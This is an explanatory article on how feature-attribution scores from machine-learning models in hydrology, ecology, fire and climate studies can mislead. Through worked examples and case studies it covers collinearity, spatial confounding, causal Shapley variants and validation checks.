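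The regional models did not all use the same predictors either, because Ford and colleagues pruned each one separately, removing predictors until none had a variance inflation factor above 10. That limit allows two predictors to have a correlation of up to 0.95, about as strong as in the rain and greenness example. Credit can also still be divided arbitrarily among overlapping rainfall totals. Suppose a flood's size is *A* + 0.5*B*, where *A* is rain on the day and *B* is rain the day before. A model that uses the two-day total *T* = *A* + *B* can represent the same relationship as 0.5*A* + 0.5*T*. If 20 mm more rain than usual falls on the flood day and the previous day is average, *A* receives a score of 10 instead of 20, and *T* receives the other 10.

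The importance of rainfall as a whole was much more stable than the exact order of the predictors. Rain on the flood day ranked high in nearly all regions, and the models predicted larger floods when there was more rain. Hydrologists would expect this without attribution scores, so it is a useful check that the models had learned something physically sensible.

Accuracy also differed widely between gauges, which the figure for the whole country did not show. In the south-west, the pruned regional model had an *R*² of 0.82 across all floods, but *R*² for individual catchments ranged from −0.94 to 0.69. A negative value means the catchment's average flood would have been a better prediction. Attribution scores for such a catchment, even if calculated perfectly, explain predictions that do not capture why its floods differ in size.

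Ford writes in the European Geosciences Union blog post *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods* that the most important predictors could change with the model's settings, the available predictors, the spatial scale or the explanation method. Ford therefore treats importance as evidence of how a model behaves in a particular setup rather than as a ranking of the real drivers.

### When location inflates importance

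A predictor can score high just because it varies smoothly across a map. Suppose a hidden property of the bedrock affects river flow, and both this property and an irrelevant predictor change gradually from west to east. The correlation between two unrelated variables would typically be about 0.03 in size with 1,061 independent catchments, but about 0.23 if neighbouring catchments are so alike that the data effectively contain 20 independent regions. A random forest can then use the irrelevant predictor as a stand-in for the bedrock property.

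*Interpreting random forests and navigating illusions of importance in spatial data* (Dumelle, 2026) examined random forests using simulations and data from 1,061 North American river catchments. Models that ignored spatial dependence could make spatially correlated predictors look more important than they were. Accounting for the dependence could improve accuracy, and it shifted importance towards predictors with more meaningful relationships to the outcome. The conference abstract reports the direction of this shift but gives no importance scores to show its size. The simulations are the stronger evidence because the true relationships in the river data are unknown.

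Statisticians call the underlying problem spatial confounding. *Spatial Confounding* (2026), a review, describes how it arises in regression. Analysts often add a flexible, smooth spatial term to absorb geographical patterns that the predictors leave unexplained. A predictor that also varies smoothly across space is collinear with that term, so its coefficient may shrink and become less certain, and sometimes its sign or statistical significance changes.

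Accounting for location can therefore also hide a real driver. In the earlier example, *Y* = *P* + *ε*, rain (*P*) is the only driver. If the model has no coordinates, removing rain and refitting raises the mean squared error by 1. If 90% of the variance in rain follows a smooth geographical gradient, and the model includes coordinates that reproduce this gradient exactly, removing rain raises the error by only 0.1.

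The right correction depends on what causes the spatial pattern. *Spatial prediction of environmental processes using random forests* (2026) simulates three causes: an unmeasured factor that varies smoothly, effects that spill over from neighbouring places, and relationships that differ from place to place. Upstream rain that causes a flood downstream is a spillover. If the model uses coordinates to capture that pattern, it may predict well but understate the importance of upstream rain.

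Adding coordinates as predictors can be sensible if the only goal is prediction. In *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*, Milà, Ludwig and colleagues found that spatial proxies, such as coordinates, improved accuracy when the model's errors were still spatially correlated without them and the training sites were spread regularly or randomly across the area. This improvement does not make the other predictors' scores easier to interpret physically.

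### Plant growth: three methods, three rankings

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent environmental constraints shape the spatial patterns of annual gross primary productivity*, studied how much carbon plants take up in a year at 166 measurement sites in China. They trained separate boosted-tree models for forests, grasslands, croplands and wetlands. After a collinearity test, they dropped one of eleven predictors and kept the other ten, including temperature and leaf area. They compared SHAP scores with simple correlations and with a path model, a set of linear regressions linked by arrows that the researchers choose in advance.

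For forests, the methods put these predictors first:

| Method | Leading predictors |
|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value | Carbon dioxide 0.14, sunlight 0.13, vapour pressure deficit 0.12 |
| Correlation with carbon uptake | Precipitation 0.74, temperature 0.68, leaf area 0.66 |
| Path model coefficient | Temperature 0.45, vapour pressure deficit −0.30, precipitation 0.20 |

The top three predictors by SHAP and by correlation do not overlap. Carbon dioxide ranked first by SHAP although its correlation with carbon uptake was only −0.16. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinear effects, interactions and predictors that vary together, and warn against a causal reading.

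More specifically, a high score for carbon dioxide may largely reflect elevation and temperature because of how they calculated the predictor. They took concentrations measured at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and converted them to mass per volume of air using local pressure and temperature. In any given year, the predictor therefore differs between sites only because pressure and temperature do. Moving from sea level at 25°C to an elevation of 3,000 m at 5°C lowers it by about 26%, while the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from 2000 to 2020 raises it by only about 12%. The boosted trees can use the predictor as a proxy for elevation and temperature even if plants do not respond to the differences in carbon dioxide at all.

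The path model supported part of the physical interpretation. In forests, dry air had a high SHAP score and a negative effect in the path model, as expected if trees close their leaf pores to save water. In grasslands, precipitation had a correlation of 0.52 with carbon uptake and the largest total effect in the path model, 0.61. But SHAP ranked soil moisture first, even though its correlation with carbon uptake was −0.15. The results support a link between water and grassland growth, but they don't consistently identify either rainfall or soil moisture as the leading driver.

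A second study shows how the outcome can favour certain predictors. *Precipitation Dominates Forest Net Primary Productivity Variations With Distinct Regional Differences* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used random forests and SHAP to explain forest growth in Yunnan, a mountainous province in south-western China. Despite the title, precipitation ranked first only in forests whose land cover had changed during the study. Elevation ranked first in stable forests, and the leading predictors in smaller regions included sunlight, temperature and forest age.

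Elevation is probably a proxy here, since it tracks temperature and can get credit for temperature's effect. The growth figures are estimates from a model that multiplies absorbed sunlight by an efficiency factor adjusted for temperature and moisture stress. The random forest was therefore partly learning a formula that already contained some of the proposed drivers. The researchers checked the growth estimates against a satellite product and found an *R*² of 0.77, but that product is also a model estimate.

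Small differences in scores can also produce large changes in rank. *Nonlinear response of vegetation productivity to climate change and human activities* ranks 14 predictors of vegetation trends in a river basin that supplies water. Temperature ranked fifth where productivity rose, tenth where it fell and then rose, and second where it rose and then fell. There, temperature had 10.08% of the importance and precipitation, in third place, had 10.05%. Precipitation was more stable, ranking second, second and third in the same three groups. A twelve-month drought index ranked first, third and first, but such indices are calculated partly from precipitation, so the two results are not independent evidence that water matters.

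Studies of forest productivity also disagree about the main driver. *Distinct Thresholds and Interactive Effects of Environmental Drivers* cites research in which temperature was the main driver of daily productivity in forests worldwide, and studies of subtropical forests in which sunlight ranked higher. Different factors may limit trees in different climates. To show this, a study would need to rule out differences in predictor range, predictor set and collinearity, since any of these can change the ranking even when plant physiology is the same.

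### Urban heat: does vegetation warm humid cities?

Borah, Datta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Physiologically Active Vegetation Reverses Its Cooling Effect in Humid Urban Climates* that vegetation can make humid cities feel hotter, which could affect how cities plant trees. They trained a random forest to predict the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, in 138 Indian cities. The predictors were night-time lights, types of urban land cover and three satellite measures of vegetation (greenness, leaf area and fPAR, the fraction of usable sunlight that plants absorb).

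The researchers conclude that greenness and leaf area generally cool cities, while high fPAR warms humid ones by up to 2°C. They attribute the warming to active plants releasing water vapour faster than the wind can remove it. This is physically possible, but fPAR measures absorbed light, not released water. It also comes from the same satellite product as leaf area, and plants with more leaves generally absorb more light. When predictors overlap this much, a model can give them opposite effects without losing much accuracy, as *f* = 2*P* − *V* did with rain and greenness.

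Background climate is another possible explanation. Borah and colleagues excluded temperature and humidity because the heat index is calculated from them. This avoids circularity, but it leaves the model without a direct measure of whether a city is in a humid region. Rain and humid air can support more vegetation, so fPAR may partly indicate which places were already humid.

Besides SHAP, the researchers used accumulated local effects, a method that changes one predictor in small steps among realistic cases and adds up the resulting changes in the prediction. Both methods link high fPAR to a higher heat index in humid subtropical cities. In semi-arid cities the results appear to conflict, with SHAP linking fPAR to a lower heat index and accumulated local effects showing the index rising at high fPAR. The two methods' results for leaf area there also have opposite signs.

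The baseline could explain such reversals. Suppose every increase of 0.1 in greenness lowers the heat index by 0.5°C, and average greenness across the country is 0.3. A city centre with a greenness of 0.2 gets a SHAP score of +0.5°C because it has less cooling vegetation than average. Someone who took the positive score to mean that greenness warms the city would get the direction of the effect wrong. Borah and colleagues used a national baseline and averaged signed scores within groups of cities, so the directions they report depend on how green each group is as well as on how the model responds to greenness.

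The study therefore weakly supports advising humid cities to avoid vegetation with high fPAR. A stronger test would add background humidity and compare neighbourhoods within the same city, or measure temperature and humidity before and after planting.

### Fire: a steadier result for dry air

Changing the predictor set can make a fire ranking look less stable than it is. *Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations* reports that surface fuel had 70.0% of the importance in a boosted-tree model of simulated burn probability. Without surface fuel, the share of one measure of vegetation continuity rose from 6.9% to 26.0%, and the share of aspect, the direction a slope faces, rose from 8.6% to 21.0%. But importance shares always add up to 100%, so the other predictors' combined share had to rise from 30% to 100%. Scaling up their original shares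 in proportion would have given vegetation continuity 23% and aspect 29%. Most of vegetation continuity's gain could therefore come from rescaling, and aspect gained less than rescaling alone would have given it.

*Fire susceptibility assessment in the Carpathians using an interpretable framework* (Manczinger, Kovács and Kovács, 2025) started with 27 candidate predictors of where fires occur and used several selection methods to produce ten smaller sets. Removing predictors with variance inflation factors of 10 or more still left a pair with a correlation of 0.916. Lowering the limit to 5 reduced the strongest correlation to 0.709 in absolute value. Cropland appeared in all ten sets and had the highest average SHAP value in the chosen model.

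That is strong evidence that cropland is a useful predictor of Carpathian fires, but it does not show whether or how cropland physically affects them. Farmers may start fires, crops and dry grass may burn easily, or cropland may mainly be a proxy for the foothills, where people live and where most fires in the dataset occurred. Agreement between selection methods cannot rule out the last explanation, because all ten sets could keep the same proxy.

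*Interpretable machine learning reveals daytime and nighttime forest fire point drivers* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) provides better support for the physical reading. It examines satellite-detected forest fires in Guizhou, a province in south-western China. No pair of continuous predictors had a correlation above 0.681, and the highest variance inflation factor was 2.7. The researchers selected predictors using permutation importance, trained three tree-based algorithms and combined them into one model, which they explained with SHAP. Relative humidity ranked first for daytime fires, night-time fires and all fires together.

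The directions of the effects were also physically plausible. Humid air and rain lowered the predicted chance of fire, while warmth and wind raised it. Scores for greenness were highest at low to moderate greenness and negative at high greenness, which fits the idea that fire needs plants to burn but lush vegetation is too moist. Collinearity is unlikely to have produced these results, because the predictors were only moderately correlated.

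The three rankings are not independent, because the dataset of all fires combines the other two. The SHAP scores came from the combined model, so they do not show whether each algorithm alone would rank humidity first. Because 81.2% of the fires occurred from February to April, humidity's score may partly reflect the season.

A study with different methods also supports the importance of dry air. *Semi-parametric bulk and tail regression using spline-based neural networks* (2025) compares two models of burned area in the United States. Minimum relative humidity was the most important predictor in both models, in every period and for both small and large fires. The order of the other weather predictors was less stable. Precipitation ranked below maximum temperature in 1990–1994 but overtook it between 1995 and 2020.

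The study concludes that dryness matters more than high temperatures for burned area. This conclusion is reasonable as a statement about the predictors, but relative humidity depends on temperature. If air at 25°C has a relative humidity of 40% and warms to 30°C without gaining or losing water vapour, its relative humidity falls to about 30%. In a model with both predictors, humidity's score can include the effect of drying that warming caused. A low score for temperature is therefore not evidence that a warmer climate would have little effect on fire.

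Rainfall's rank is similarly stable in a study of debris flows, the fast-moving mixtures of mud and rock that can follow heavy rain on burned slopes. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction* (2026) reports that rainfall measures ranked high in all four models it compares, while the ranks of burn severity and soil erodibility varied substantially. In one model, the top three predictors were peak 15-minute rainfall, total storm rainfall and peak 30-minute rainfall. All three describe the same storm, so the evidence that rainfall measures matter as a group is much stronger than the evidence that the 15-minute peak matters most.

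## When can an attribution score support a causal claim?

An attribution score can support a causal claim if the researcher also knows which variables affect which. The scores cannot supply this knowledge, because different physical mechanisms can produce identical data and identical models. Researchers often record it in a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Causal inference for process understanding in Earth sciences*, Massmann, Gentine and Runge (2021) note that leaving out an arrow is often a strong assumption too, because it rules out a direct effect.

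### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Massmann and colleagues simulated days on which aerosols, or airborne particles, both made clouds more likely and blocked sunlight. Cloudy days received 158 W/m² less sunlight than clear days, but the clouds themselves accounted for only 68 W/m². The rest arose because cloudy days also had about twice as much aerosol. To recover the true figure, a researcher can compare cloudy and clear days with the same amount of aerosol and average the differences over all days:

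$$\mathbb E[Y\mid do(C=c)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E[Y\mid C=c,\,A=a_i].$$

Here *Y* is sunlight, *C* is cloud cover and *a*ᵢ is the aerosol on day *i*. The notation *do*(*C* = *c*) means that someone sets the cloud cover to *c* instead of observing it.

Kretschmer, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Causal Pathways of Teleconnections*, used weather records to show that summer rain in Denmark and summer rain in the Mediterranean have a correlation of −0.24, although neither affects the other. The North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern linked to the position of the Atlantic storm track, affects both, with standardised effects of −0.58 and 0.42. The product of these effects is −0.24. When they removed the oscillation's influence from both series, the correlation shrank to 0.01.

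A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. El Niño changes the position of the North Pacific jet stream, which affects winter rain in California. When Kretschmer and colleagues predicted Californian rain from both, El Niño had a coefficient of 0.05 and the jet stream 0.79. El Niño looks almost irrelevant because the regression holds the jet stream fixed, so El Niño's coefficient leaves out the effect it has through the jet stream.

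A collider is a variable that two others both affect, such as the greenness of a field, which rain and irrigation both increase. Even if farmers irrigate without regard to the weather, rain and irrigation are negatively related among equally green fields, because a green field without irrigation must have had rain. Holding a variable fixed can therefore remove a false association, hide a real effect or create a new false association, depending on the variable's position in the graph.

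### One set of scores, two mechanisms

Suppose that rain *P* makes vegetation greener and that the plants then release water into the air. Let *V* be greenness and *Y* the water released, with

$$V=0.8P+e,\qquad Y=V+\varepsilon.$$

Both *P* and *V* have a variance of 1, and the noise terms are independent. Greenness is a mediator. The best model is *f* = *V*, because rain adds no information once greenness is known. In a month with *P* = *V* = 1, rain's marginal Shapley value is 0 and its conditional value is 0.4, with the rest attributed to greenness. Both values match those for the same model earlier. One extra unit of rain would raise *Y* by 0.8, so both methods understate rain's total effect.

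Now suppose that the plants release no water and that it all evaporates from the soil. Rain raises soil moisture *M*, and greenness merely registers it:

$$M=0.8P+e,\qquad V=M,\qquad Y=M+\varepsilon.$$

Rain, greenness and the outcome have the same joint distribution as before, so the best model and all the scores above do not change. Lowering greenness by one unit would lower *Y* by one unit under the plant mechanism, but under the soil mechanism, clearing the vegetation without altering soil moisture would not change *Y*. Kretschmer and colleagues compare a predictor like greenness in the soil case to a barometer, whose reading predicts the air pressure even though moving the needle by hand does not change the pressure.

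No method that uses only the model and these data can tell the two mechanisms apart. A longer record would not help, because both mechanisms predict the same record. Correia, Dee and colleagues make the general point in *Best practices for moving from correlation to causation in ecological research* that even unlimited data cannot verify causal assumptions. They add that predictive accuracy does not validate a causal model.

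### Asymmetric Shapley values

One way to use causal knowledge is to restrict the order in which the calculation reveals the predictors. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, replace the equal average over all orders with a weighted one:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(B_i^{\pi})\bigr].$$

*B*ᵢ is the set of predictors that come before *i* in the order *π*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Orders in which a known cause comes after its effect get a weight of zero. The user does not need a complete causal graph, because the method averages over every order that the known relationships allow.

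With rain placed first, rain scores 0.8 and greenness 0.2 in the example. Rain's score then equals its total effect on *Y* under both the plant and the soil mechanism. Greenness gets only the part of the prediction that was not expected from rain alone. The paper also describes the opposite order, which puts immediate causes first. Greenness then scores 1 and rain 0, so a study has to report which order it used.

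Frye and colleagues tested their method on a network that predicts income from census data. They placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other predictors, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. This is because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and the ordinary calculation had credited those predictors separately.

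The method assumes that a cause and its effects share no confounder, because its conditional averages are the same whatever the reason two predictors are correlated. If the season caused the whole correlation of 0.8, placing rain first would still give rain a score of 0.8. This is a bigger problem for rainfall than for a person's age or sex, which few other variables in a census could have influenced.

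*Causal Shapley Values* points out another weakness. An arrow can change the scores even when the effect it represents has zero strength. Suppose a model outputs 1 when fuel is plentiful and the weather is dry, and 0 otherwise. The two conditions are independent, and each occurs half the time. When both occur, their ordinary Shapley values are 0.375 each. If the researcher places fuel first, fuel scores 0.25 and dryness 0.5, although neither condition affects the other.

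### Causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values keep all the orders but change the value function to

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

The calculation gives the model's average prediction if someone were to set the known predictors to their values and the other predictors responded as the causal graph implies. The intervention that Janzing and colleagues describe instead edits some of the model's inputs and leaves the others unchanged. The table applies the paper's formulas to *f* = *V* in the month with *P* = *V* = 1.

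| Assumed relationship | Rain: conditional | Rain: asymmetric conditional | Rain: causal | Rain: asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain affects greenness | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Greenness affects rain | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A third variable affects both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Greenness always receives the part of the prediction not credited to rain. Marginal values would give rain a score of 0 in every case. Of the other methods, only those that use *do* give rain no credit when a third variable explains the correlation. When rain affects greenness, rain's causal score is half its total effect, because greenness is set before rain in half the orders. This score is entirely an indirect effect, since the model has no term for rain.

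The R and Python software *shapr* (2025) implements both approaches. The user does not need a complete causal graph, only a partial causal order in which predictors that interact with one another are grouped together. For causal values, the user must also state whether a confounder affects each group. The software assumes these statements are correct, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

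Causal Shapley values still describe effects on the model's prediction, which can differ from effects on the physical outcome. Under the soil mechanism, they give greenness 0.6 even if the graph correctly shows that greenness does not affect *Y*, because changing the greenness input changes *f* = *V*. A variant called do-Shapley replaces the model's output with the physical outcome. It gives greenness 0.6 and rain 0.4 under the plant mechanism, and greenness 0 and rain 0.8 under the soil mechanism. It can distinguish the two mechanisms only because the researcher has already stated which one is true.

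### When a collider reverses a score

Causal graphs also matter when a model predicts a cause from its effects, as when researchers reconstruct past rainfall from vegetation. Suppose rain *P* and irrigation *I* are independent, and greenness is *V* = *P* + *I*. The best model of rain is *f* = *V* − *I*, which subtracts the greening due to irrigation. Irrigation is a suppressor, like the wind in the earlier rain-gauge example.

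In a month when rain is average and irrigation is one unit above normal, *I* = *V* = 1 and the model correctly predicts 0. The scores are as follows.

| Method | Greenness | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 1 | −1 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, irrigation first | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.25 | 0 |

Irrigation and rain both make fields greener, so greenness is a collider, and among equally green fields, more irrigation means less rain. This produces the negative scores in the first three rows, which a reader might mistake for evidence that irrigation reduces rainfall.

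Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, designed their method to prevent this error. When it measures what predictor *i* adds to a set *S* of other predictors, it treats the others as variables that someone has set, not as observations:

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X_i,\,do(S)]-\mathbb E[Y\mid do(S)].$$

It then averages these differences with the usual Shapley weights. In the example, *Y* is rain. If someone set greenness artificially, it would no longer carry any information about rain, and there would be no reason to correct it for irrigation. The drawback is that the scores no longer have to add up to the prediction. Here they total 0.25, although the prediction equals the baseline.

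Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight predictors each. They compared one predictor's coefficient when it was alone in the model with its coefficient when a second predictor was included. When the second predictor was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the first one's coefficient considerably, while setting it by intervention did not. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, but it relies on linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise. The simulations had these properties, but vegetation and climate data may lack both.

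They also predicted the amount of one protein in cells from seven others, using a known causal graph. One of the seven had a slightly positive association with the target on its own, but ordinary Shapley values showed a mixed or even negative association. With cc-Shapley, the association stayed positive. This fits their explanation, but the correct scores for real proteins are unknown, so agreement with the one-predictor result doesn't prove that cc-Shapley is right.

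A positive cc-Shapley score does not identify a cause. By design, the method keeps non-causal associations between the outcome and the predictor being scored, because otherwise greenness could never receive credit for predicting rain. Its formula gives greenness a score of 0.6 under both the plant and soil mechanisms. The method also assumes that the graph is correct and includes every common cause.

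### Drawing a graph when vegetation and climate interact

Causal graphs of this kind cannot contain loops, but rain affects vegetation and vegetation affects rain. Massmann and colleagues solve this problem in principle by giving each variable a separate node for each time step. Rain in May can affect greenness in June, which can affect rain in July, without any arrow pointing back in time.

The time steps have to be shorter than the feedback. If plants respond to rain within two weeks and the vapour they release feeds more rain later that month, monthly averages mix both directions of influence. The burned-area data have a similar problem, because greenness affects fire and an early fire lowers the same month's greenness. The software lets a researcher put such variables in one interacting group, but the equal split of 0.4 in the last row of the earlier table then comes from the Shapley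 formula and does not measure which direction is stronger.

Massmann and colleagues argue that Earth scientists often know the graph from physics already, and cite El Niño's effect on rain in western America. That is convincing for a large, well-studied process. It is less so for a burned-area model with fifteen predictors and unmeasured variables such as fuel moisture. They consider causal analysis most promising under any of these conditions:

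- The observed variables include everything that affects the outcome of interest.
- The cause is independent of how the rest of the system develops. A volcanic eruption is a plausible example.
- Past observations are enough to reconstruct the state of the system.

If the necessary confounder is missing and no further assumption can replace it, the effect remains unknown however many observations there are.

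Correia and colleagues describe three assumptions that link associations to causes. Causal sufficiency means that the analysis includes every common cause. The causal Markov condition means that two variables related only through a common cause become independent once that cause is known. Faithfulness, stated loosely, means that statistically independent variables have no causal relationship. It can fail when effects cancel. If warming adds one unit of plant growth by lengthening the season and removes one unit by drying the soil, temperature and growth are uncorrelated although both effects are real.

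### When model analysis can support a causal claim

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish between auditing a model and using it to learn about the world. An auditor may want to know how a flood model responds to impossible weather, but a scientist needs properties of the model that correspond to something in the world.

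They advise researchers to start with the scientific question, express it as a mathematical quantity, and check whether they could answer it with the best possible model before choosing an explanation method. Researchers should then estimate the answer and calculate its uncertainty, including the error in the fitted model. With the best possible model, they could find out how well greenness predicts water release, but not what would happen if they cleared the vegetation, because *f* = *V* is the best model under both mechanisms.

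Supervised models learn associations, but Freiesleben and colleagues describe three situations in which analysing them can still support causal conclusions. In the simplest, the predictors are causally independent of one another and cause the outcome. An accurate model's response to each predictor then matches the physical response. Climate predictors rarely meet this condition outside an experiment.

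In the second situation, predictors can be correlated, but the model must include those that block every backdoor path. A backdoor path is a non-causal route from the cause to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the cause. In the cloud example, it runs from cloud back to aerosol and on to sunlight. To block it, a researcher can train a model on both cloud and aerosol, predict sunlight for every day with the cloud input set to "cloudy" and then to "clear", and average the differences. An accurate model gives the correct reduction of 68 W/m².

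This procedure is a partial dependence plot, and the average for each cloud setting is also the marginal value function with only cloud known. Marginal explanations can therefore have a causal meaning, but that meaning comes from the causal graph. Freiesleben and colleagues consider marginal filling unsuitable for questions about association because it creates unrealistic cases, and the same problem can affect causal estimates. In the simulation, only 5% of days are clear when aerosol is at 95% of its maximum, so the prediction for clear days at that aerosol level depends on little data.

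Routinely removing correlated predictors can break the backdoor condition. Cloud and aerosol have a correlation of about 0.58 in the simulation, so a rule against correlations above 0.5 would delete one of them. If it deleted aerosol, the estimated effect of clouds would rise to 158 W/m². But to estimate the total effect of rain under the plant mechanism, the researcher should leave out greenness because it is a mediator. The best model is then 0.8*P*, and rain scores 0.8 when *P* = 1. A model with every available predictor may therefore give the right effect for one predictor and the wrong effect for another.

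The third situation requires both ordinary observations and data in which someone has changed the predictors. Some training methods look for a model that stays accurate on both. If the soil mechanism is true, a model that relies on greenness will fail on plots where someone has cleared the vegetation but kept the soil moisture the same. Explanations of a model that stays accurate on both kinds of data can describe effects in the world, at least for the kinds of change that the data include.

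### Statistical, predictive and causal relevance

The word "important" can refer to several of these properties at once. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate them by defining what would make a predictor irrelevant in each sense. For the model *f* = *V*, their definitions give the following results.

| Kind of relevance | A predictor is irrelevant if | Rain | Greenness, plant mechanism | Greenness, soil mechanism |
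|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The model's output never depends on it | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Statistical, on its own | It is independent of the outcome | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Statistical, given the others | It adds no information to the other predictors | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Predictive | The best achievable accuracy is the same without it | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant |
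| Causal | Changing it would not change the outcome | Relevant | Relevant | Irrelevant |

Rain is causally relevant under both mechanisms, although it fails three of the other four tests. Greenness passes all four of those tests whether or not it has any physical effect. A study that reports a predictor as important for accuracy has tested the fourth row, and it needs a separate argument to show causal relevance, the fifth row.

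Randomisation provides such an argument. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a predictor whose value is set at random is causally relevant exactly when it is statistically relevant on its own. This is because random assignment breaks any link between the predictor and the other causes of the outcome. Rainfall and greenness are not randomly assigned in nature, so the result does not apply to an ordinary climate record.

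Raskutti and colleagues also compared importance methods on ten artificial mechanisms, each with six structured predictors and twelve irrelevant ones. For most methods they used the true response function instead of a fitted model, which largely avoids errors from training. In one mechanism, which resembles the soil example, unmeasured variables affect the outcome and the six predictors only reflect them. These six are relevant in every sense except the causal one, so a method that correctly measures predictive relevance would be wrong about the causal role of all six.

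Another mechanism has two chains of three predictors, in which only the last predictor in each chain acts directly on the outcome. SAGE, which calculates Shapley values for accuracy, gave credit to the earlier predictors. MinShap, which uses a predictor's smallest contribution instead of its average, gave them none. The earlier predictors add no information once the last one in each chain is known, but changing them would affect the outcome, so which method is right depends on which of these the score is meant to measure.

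### Scores as a source of hypotheses

An attribution score can help researchers decide what to investigate even when it cannot establish a cause. Correia and colleagues cite the common cause principle, under which two variables are statistically dependent only if one causes the other or a third variable causes both. A researcher who finds a reliable association therefore has a short list of explanations to test. Raskutti and colleagues describe a similar use in genomics, where importance scores can help researchers choose which molecules to alter in a follow-up experiment.

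In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) designed a score for drawing up such lists. They argue that an importance score cannot pick out only the causes, because observational data cannot distinguish a chain *X* → *Z* → *Y* from a fork *X* ← *Z* → *Y*. They designed their score to be positive exactly when a causal path connects the predictor and the outcome, in either direction, or when the two share a common ancestor in the graph. To score a predictor, the method removes everything related to it from the other predictors, then measures how much accuracy the predictor adds. Their proof that this works assumes jointly normal data and faithfulness.

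In the water-release example, the method first removes the part of greenness that rain predicts. Adding rain then accounts for 0.64 of the total explainable variance of 1, so rain stays on the list. Greenness also stays, under both mechanisms. When the task is to reconstruct rainfall, irrigation scores zero and drops out. In the water-release example, a conditional permutation score would have given rain zero and removed the only measured variable that drives the outcome under both mechanisms.

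## Which checks can expose a false physical reading?

Researchers can test whether a high attribution score reflects a physical cause or a proxy by examining cases where the two explanations predict different results. Agreement among retrained networks can't distinguish them, because all the networks may rely on the same proxy. Adding predictors in stages can't either, because it measures only how much the predictors' information overlaps.

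### Breaking the usual correlation

One check is to remove the seasonal cycle by subtracting each calendar month's average from every predictor and from the outcome, then retrain the model and recalculate the scores. Suppose the seasonal cycle accounts for 80% of the variance in each of the two series *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the outcome is *X*₁ plus noise with a variance of 1. Before the subtraction, *X*₂ alone explains 32% of the variance in the outcome, although it has no effect on the outcome. Afterwards, *X*₂ explains none of the variance, while *X*₁ still explains 17%.

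A predictor that passes may still be a proxy. If half of the non-seasonal variance in each series came from the same weather systems, *X*₂ would still explain about 4%. The check can also reject a real driver. The height of the midday sun at a site varies almost entirely with the season, so its score would fall to zero even if light controlled plant growth there.

Irrigated land separates rain from greenness much more sharply. On the irrigated field in a drought, *f* = *P* predicts −1 and *f* = *V* predicts 1. If the outcome still equals rain plus noise, their expected squared errors are 1 and 5. Four such observations are enough to make the difference twice its standard error, compared with about 170 years of ordinary data. However, irrigation can also affect the outcome. If the outcome is river flow, taking irrigation water from the river or letting it drain back would change the flow directly,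 and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of rain.

Comparing recently cleared plots with untouched ones can help distinguish the plant and soil mechanisms in the water-release example, because lowering greenness lowers the outcome only if the plants release the water. With a noise variance of 1 and eight pairs of plots, an average difference of one unit would be twice its standard error. But bare soil receives more sun and may dry out. If clearing lowered soil moisture by half a unit, the outcome would also fall by half a unit under the soil mechanism, so the researcher has to measure soil moisture too.

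### Holding out regions and periods

When nobody has irrigated or cleared the land, a researcher can at least test a model on places and years left out of its training data, where some of the correlations in that data may not hold. In *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured how this kind of testing affects both accuracy and importance scores. They trained random forests to predict departures from normal maize yields using 37 climate predictors, including monthly rain, temperature and sunlight from three months before sowing to seven months after. The climate data described real conditions, but the yields came from LPJmL, a crop model that calculates photosynthesis, water supply and growth from daily weather.

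The researchers set aside the last six years and two regions. They used cross-validation on the remaining 1.5 million data points, dividing them into 20 parts and testing on each part a model trained on the other 19. When the parts were chosen at random, the forests had an *R*² of 0.82. A forest trained on all 1.5 million points had an *R*² of 0.43 in the held-out years, 0.57 in the held-out regions and 0.40 where both were new. With yields from a second crop model, *R*² fell from 0.62 to 0.25. Random division puts neighbouring grid cells from the same year into both the training and test data, so it mostly tests whether the model can fill gaps between similar cases. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling*, warn that the same problem inflates accuracy estimates for models of where species live.

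The explanations also changed. When Sweet and colleagues split the data into random parts, permutation importance ranked sunlight in the third month before sowing fifth of the 37 predictors, above sunlight in any month of the growing season. When they grouped the data into 20 clusters with similar climates and tested each forest on a cluster left out of its training, that predictor fell to the bottom third, and sunlight in the third month after sowing took fifth place. The forests themselves hardly differed between the two schemes, judging by internal importance scores that do not need test data. The ranking changed mainly because the researchers tested the forests on different data.

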